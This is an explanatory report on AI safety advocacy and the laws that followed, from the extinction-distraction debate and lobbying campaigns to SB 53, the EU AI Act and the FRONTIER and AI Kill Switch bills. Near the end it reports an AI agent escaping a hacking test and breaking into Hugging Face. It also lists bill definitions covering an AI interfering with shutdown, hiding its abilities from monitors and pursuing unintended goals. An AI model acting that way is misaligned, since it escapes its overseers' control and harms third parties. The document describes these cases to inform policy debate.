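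Gebru and colleagues also argued that people who think of a model as a "powerful digital mind" may hold it responsible for what it does, when responsibility belongs to the company that built it. A regulator who thinks this way may look for ways to control a mind and forget to demand the training data. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that would force companies to disclose that data and answer for their products' output. They overstated their case in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it raised propaganda and job losses and called for legal liability. But it did not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work companies use.

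Müller and Spielkamp take a milder position. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention but object to making general AI the sole focus. They mainly criticise longtermist arithmetic. If a trillion people might live in the future, a 1% chance of extinction counts as an expected loss of ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive today and outweighs any present injustice. They add that the method gives more weight to dangers with short, simple causes. Human rights abuses might also lead to catastrophe, by eroding democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a common threat, but this longer chain of events is harder to put into a formula.

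This objection is serious against anyone who sets priorities by expected value alone, but weaker against a senator who treats extinction as one danger among several, as the wording of the May statement allows.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention from real harms. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the cause is easy to mistake. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment led to more worry about extinction.

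### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

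One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

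The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection were right about individuals, ratings of present harms should have fallen. Mostly they did not:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
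| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (second study), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (second study), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the objection. It just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third study. Participants also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes. Present harms remained their top concern even after they read about extinction.

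That is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which frightening headlines push other worries out of people's minds, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. Legislative time is limited, so a committee chair who spends a day on one danger has a day less for another, whereas a survey participant can rate both highly. The participants also read only a few headlines in a single sitting, while officials heard from the same organisations for months. By 2024, even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. Hoes qualified the claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A review of research on how people humanise chatbots, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding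 and regulatory attention as unresolved.

A proper test of the objection would count hearings, bills and budgets before and after the spring of 2023, and compare legislatures that heard a lot about extinction with others that heard little. The rough record offers the objection limited support. Bletchley fits it, but the May hearing, the executive order and eight of the nine Insight Forums do not. Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than in any of its earlier grants to the group. Some legislators took the objection seriously. The House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

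In the Senate, AI innovation took priority over both camps' concerns. The Insight Forums led in May 2024 to a 31-page policy roadmap that contained few explicit safeguards and recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on catastrophic risk, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the roadmap "has no destination".

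## How do advocacy groups influence lawmakers?

Many legislators wanted to do something about AI after 2023, but few had staff who understood it. The Office of Technology Assessment once gave Congress technical advice, and it wrote about 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Companies, lobbyists and outside groups now provide that advice, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

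Staff are also short of time. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated that a typical congressional staffer can spend one hour a year on each AI proposal, or closer to 20 to 30 minutes after interruptions. He assumed that the staffer works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. Dividing those hours among 20 topics leaves 25 for AI, which has about 25 proposals. The figures are guesses, but they help explain why advocacy groups work so hard just to be heard.

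### Placing experts in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and pays for them to work in government. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023):

1. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy is made.
2. They talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and each side decides whether the match suits it.
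3. Horizon funds a full-time placement for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or the executive branch. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House. According to Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, more than 80 fellows had taken placements since 2022, and Horizon planned to place 35 more in 2026. Many stay in government afterwards.

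It is hard to tell how much a Horizon fellow influences a lawmaker's work. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted one and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon's fellows do not all share one view, and some others have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

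### Lobbying congressional staff

The Center for AI Policy lobbied openly for laws against catastrophic risk. It started in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby without limit. Green-Lowe reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with the equivalent of about six full-time staff. The Center tried to meet with most of the staffers who handled AI policy for half an hour each quarter. To meet others, it held happy hours and panels on subjects such as AI and music. At a "demo day" on Capitol Hill in February 2025, 14 university teams demonstrated AI risks to staffers.

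The Center also wrote a complete model bill, the Responsible AI Act, so that lawmakers' offices could debate specific text. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to commission private audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block a release if an audit was inadequate. Groups that suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue. The Center published the bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to attract Republicans, shifting some of the work from government officials to private auditors.

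Three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power. None of the bills became law, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He did not name the offices, because that would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

The Center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. A former employee later attributed the closure to hiring too quickly, putting people in jobs that did not suit them, and losing two founding members early. The employee also thought funders demanded more of advocacy groups than of research groups. The Center's legal form made fundraising harder, because many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot give to a 501(c)(4).

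### Building coalitions

Staffers often asked the Center what some other group thought of its proposals. Green-Lowe explained that most offices want to support only bills that could pass, and that depends on who is for and against them. A joint letter lets staffers see where the signing groups stand before they ask.

Americans for Responsible Innovation uses this method. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who had helped to start an effective altruism group at Harvard, co-founded it in 2023 and at first paid for it himself, according to Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. On 16 September 2026 the group and its allies wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, who were working on a federal AI law. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, set out minimum demands:

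- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should evaluate advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal rules should be a floor, so that states can add stricter ones.

Twenty organisations and five individuals signed. AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They agreed that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". No trade union signed, and neither did the AI Now Institute or the Algorithmic Justice League.

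### Briefing legislators one by one

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In late 2024 its staff, who had no contacts in the UK Parliament or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, began approaching their members. They offered each politician a private briefing and then asked for a public signature.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which it asks politicians to sign, is milder than the group's goal. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The statement mentions extinction only as something that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have warned about. A politician can therefore sign without predicting extinction or supporting a ban.

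MPs and staffers who saw the draft still predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word, García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez, who gave the briefings for ControlAI, found the first ten supporters the hardest to win. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt existing law.

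ControlAI had more than 100 supporters by December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*. The pseudonymous lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, puts the total at 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, so roughly 7% of MPs had signed. Among politicians who took a meeting and were not already supporters, about half then signed. That rate probably overstates how persuasive the meetings are, since people who accept one are likely to be more open to the argument than those who ignore the email.

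The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. It has a declared conflict of interest, because its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, had recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI was recruiting at about twice that rate, with roughly three people doing the work. However, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union gained the support of 87 MPs in about a year, more than ControlAI had in the Commons. Friends of the Earth, with a far larger staff, collected 412 MPs' signatures and got a climate law within about three and a half years. ControlAI has recruited quickly for an unfamiliar cause, but it has not yet obtained a law.

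### From a briefing to a bill

One proposal, that ministers should be able to shut down dangerous AI, shows how a briefing can lead to legislative text:

1. ControlAI briefed parliamentarians on superintelligence and asked for their support. One of them interrupted a briefing to ask what he or she could actually do about it. García Martínez has since tried to suggest a next step earlier in each conversation.
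2. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supported the campaign, drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill with advice from ControlAI. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The definition of an emergency includes a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes, including superintelligence.
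3. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment, and on 18 March 2026 the group submitted it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.
4. Sobel then proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

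Later that month, Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, received a written answer about international rules for superintelligence (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister said Britain preferred to regulate most AI where people use it and described how the AI Security Institute shares information with other countries, but he did not mention a prohibition. In under two years, ControlAI had helped get the idea into legislative text and in front of ministers, but it had not changed the policy.

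### Protesting in public

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, relies more on volunteers and street protest. It wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. In June 2025, members demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a safety promise. Two months later, PauseAI published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation, as Time reported.

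Protest may reduce a movement's access to powerful people. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI in the United States, has written that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because such campaigns could jeopardise the institutions' influence, according to a comment on the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, raised a related concern in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, warning that many safety advocates risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

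### Did donors capture Washington's agenda?

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes how Schumer's three main partners on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

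Critics told Politico that the network was distracting Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts choose the work, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them.

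Outsiders can check only part of that reply. Horizon's largest listed funders for 2024 were National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million), according to tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without appearing in the recipient's records.

Bordelon's reporting shows that the donors had access, but not that they controlled the agenda. Access is an advantage when a staffer has half an hour a year for a proposal. In 2024, however, Politico described a rival campaign, led by IBM and Meta, that was persuading lawmakers to worry less. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". The licensing plan did not advance, which suggests that the fellows had not captured Congress.

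In November 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made almost the opposite charge, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn the public against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who added up what a few donors had given to study or reduce existential risk. Open Philanthropy answered that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of all parties recognise. Sacks's explanation also fits poorly with what people fear. A successful campaign about extinction should have moved existential risk up the public's list of concerns about AI, but the Seismic Foundation, a marketing group that works on AI safety, found that it ranks last, below lost jobs and damage to relationships.

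### How the money compares

| Who | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nearly $69 million | Federal lobbying in 2022 | Lazzaro |
| Meta | $26 million | Lobbying in 2025 | Transformer |
| Google | $16.5 million | Lobbying in 2025 | Transformer |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $6 million | Lobbying in 2025 | Transformer |
| Horizon | $2.66 million | All spending in its first year as an independent nonprofit | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
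| Open Philanthropy | Over $330 million | All work on harms from future AI, up to October 2023 | Matsakis |

The last row covers several years and consists largely of research and training, so it can mislead. The former Center for AI Policy employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. That share of Open Philanthropy's total would be under $10 million over all those years, about what the five companies spent on lobbying every two months in 2022. The companies also lobby on taxes, competition and many other issues, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI lobbying.

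Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, according to a count by Green-Lowe that García Martínez quotes. In Britain, lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with roughly one with ControlAI. ControlAI's focus on backbenchers partly explains the gap.

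Industry also uses the methods that Politico criticised. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google and Microsoft were helping to fund congressional staff who worked on AI. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

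### Research or advocacy?

Green-Lowe blamed the Center's money troubles partly on the movement's preference for research over advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He reasoned that the movement's influence is roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so better ideas achieve almost nothing if that power is close to zero.

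The formula also implies that a movement should strengthen whichever factor is weaker. If Q is 8 and P is 2, their product is 16. One more unit of quality raises it to 18, while one more unit of advocacy raises it to 24. But headcounts don't measure Q or P. If Q grows as Rᵃ with the number of researchers R, and P as Aᵇ with the number of advocates A, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is a/b. Three to one would be right if research responded three times as strongly as advocacy to extra people, but nobody has measured either exponent.

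Treating the two factors as separate has other problems. Q is negative for a bad law, so stronger advocacy for it does more damage. Research adds to P because officials listen to experts, and advocacy can improve Q. García Martínez found that hard questions from parliamentarians forced ControlAI to think its policies through. The formula also leaves out opponents, and a group that doubles its meetings may gain nothing if companies triple theirs.

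Both groups' experience supports the modest version of Green-Lowe's claim. He met many staffers who had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, a decade after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. British parliamentarians were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people. Published research had plainly not reached these staffers and parliamentarians. The evidence for shifting most of the movement's resources is thinner, because 406 meetings in Washington and 125 signatures in Britain had produced no law. That could mean there were too few advocates, or that legislators' ignorance was not the main obstacle.

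Funders are wary of advocacy partly out of habit and partly because clumsy advocacy can make an issue partisan or lock in bad rules, while failed research usually wastes only money. The Center's former employee replied that AI was becoming a political issue with or without safety advocates. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a fairness and accountability group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps had already polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now treat AI safety as a side to join or resist, just when they need to pay more attention to AI's effects on civil rights.

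## What have the campaigns changed in law?

AI safety campaigners have had more success in state capitals than in Washington. By December 2026 they had helped pass laws in California and New York, and the European Union had binding rules for the most capable models. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

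The state laws mostly make companies publish safety rules and follow them. Companies still choose how strict the rules are.

### California's vetoed bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Its official sponsors, meaning the groups that helped to write it and lobbied for it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. In its final form, a developer of such a model would have had to:

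- write a safety protocol, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check;
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

Most large AI developers, many technology investors and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. They argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate the technology itself. They said a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot foresee what others will do with it.

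The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a small model making decisions in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one writing emails. That is a reasonable criticism of any size threshold, but it probably did not decide the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law that uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The later law dropped SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and limit on what companies could release.

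### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended in June 2025 that the state concentrate on transparency, and Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow that advice. Encode and Economic Security Action California, which had also sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

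The law's main duties fall on developers with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue. They work as follows:

1. The company publishes a frontier safety framework. Besides thresholds and safeguards, it has to cover how the company protects the model from theft and manages risks from using the model internally.
2. The company must follow the framework it has published.
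3. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
4. The company reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond.
5. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

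Suppose a company has written that it will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, then skips the test to release a model before a rival. It would be breaking the law under SB 53, whereas under a voluntary framework it would risk some bad publicity.

But the company still decides which capabilities count as dangerous, who tests for them and when to rewrite the document. If it wants to skip next year's test, it can lawfully delete the promise first, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. It also has an incentive to write vaguely, because a vague promise is hard to break. The maximum fine for one violation amounts to 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

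Defenders of this approach reply that nobody yet knows the right thresholds and that a legislature's guess would soon be out of date. Publication at least lets outsiders compare companies and see when one lowers its standards.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. Encode campaigned for it, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, and technology trade groups and investors opposed it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

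Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York still goes further than California by requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creating an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of enforcement yet.

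In both states, legislators voted to restrict what companies could release, but the governors would accept only a duty to disclose. Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, the only one of the three states' laws to require outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon. By late July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan listed SB 315 among existing state statutes.

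### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, contained little about general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to include them, and after ChatGPT it was hard to argue for leaving them out. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties and largely got them.

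Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Gebru and colleagues had called for compulsory disclosure of training data in their reply to the pause letter, so the Act also gives the AI ethics community something it wanted.

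The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes in detail how to do this, much as a company's own framework would. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties either way.

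The European Commission can demand information, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can examine whether a company kept its promises, while the Commission can also examine whether those promises were adequate.

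### The fight over preemption

State laws matter less if Congress can preempt them, which means overriding them with a federal law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been unenforceable from the start.

AI safety groups fought the moratorium alongside child-protection campaigners, musicians, Republican governors and most state attorneys general. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to save it with a five-year compromise, but his partner in the deal, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, pulled out. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once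 the deal had collapsed. Because the coalition was so broad, people worried about extinction can claim only part of the credit.

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. Under the order, which he signed on 11 December 2025, a task force at the Justice Department would contest states' AI laws, and any state whose rules the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to some federal funding for broadband. The order could not repeal state laws, so the task force would have to win in court. On 20 March 2026, the White House instead asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

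Industry's main argument is that complying with many different laws is costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so very little of the total is a direct saving. States have still passed AI laws despite industry's objections. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the association had asked him to veto.

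By late 2026 the two sides were arguing mainly about whether a federal law should set a ceiling or a floor for state rules. If Congress required one outside audit a year, a ceiling would bar Illinois from requiring two, while a floor would let it do so and leave companies facing different rules in different states.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had rejected licences for frontier AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft for public comment. They had not formally introduced it. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities had motivated her. In her case, as in 2023, a new model seems to have prompted action that years of briefings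 had not.

Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. They would also have to hire government-licensed private "independent verification organisations" to assess whether their safeguards worked. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the system with a budget of $100 million a year, up from $15 million now. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce the rules.

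In exchange, states would be unable to regulate AI model development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper adds that developers' duties would also expire after three years.

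The draft treated the two research communities differently. It would have turned the state laws on catastrophic risk into national rules but overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and civil rights and privacy laws would have stayed in force.

Safety groups nevertheless criticized the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology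 companies, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return".

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It updates the parts of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases' *What They’re Saying*. Two Republicans and two other Democrats joined them as sponsors. The duties grow with the size of the developer:

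| Developer | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a framework; pass an annual outside audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

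Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill goes well beyond SB 53. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with an empty one. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which is different from checking that the company followed its own rules. Safeguards would count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, and developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, so lenient verdicts are an obvious danger. The bill acknowledges this by having Congress's auditors report every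 year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only with new findings. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one.

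As introduced, the bill also barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. Unlike the June draft, Trahan's summary gave no end date for this ban. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that made the federal rules a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would still apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had demanded this change in their September letter to the Senate. But the revision came two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, which may have mattered more than the letter.

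### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

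The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Their operators would have to keep the ability to shut them down. If the secretary of homeland security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, he or she could order a company to restrict or shut down its system. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), such incidents include:

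- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor;
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second of these requires anyone to have suffered harm. The government could therefore act early. It could also shut down a widely used product over a fairly small malfunction, although the order has to be proportionate. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to court, but the order would have no fixed end date.

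The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act would cover this kind of incident better, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control and its emergency orders can restrict a company's internal use of a model.

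Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. Lieu and Moran's bill does specify who decides. But the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the commerce secretary's orders. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, two departments could claim authority over the same emergency.

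A clear procedure would also limit the government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreign sales, to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it had to cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. LawAI argues that it is a serious problem for the government to use doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, and that Congress should fix it.

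### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the most far-reaching bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get the department's approval before releasing it. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

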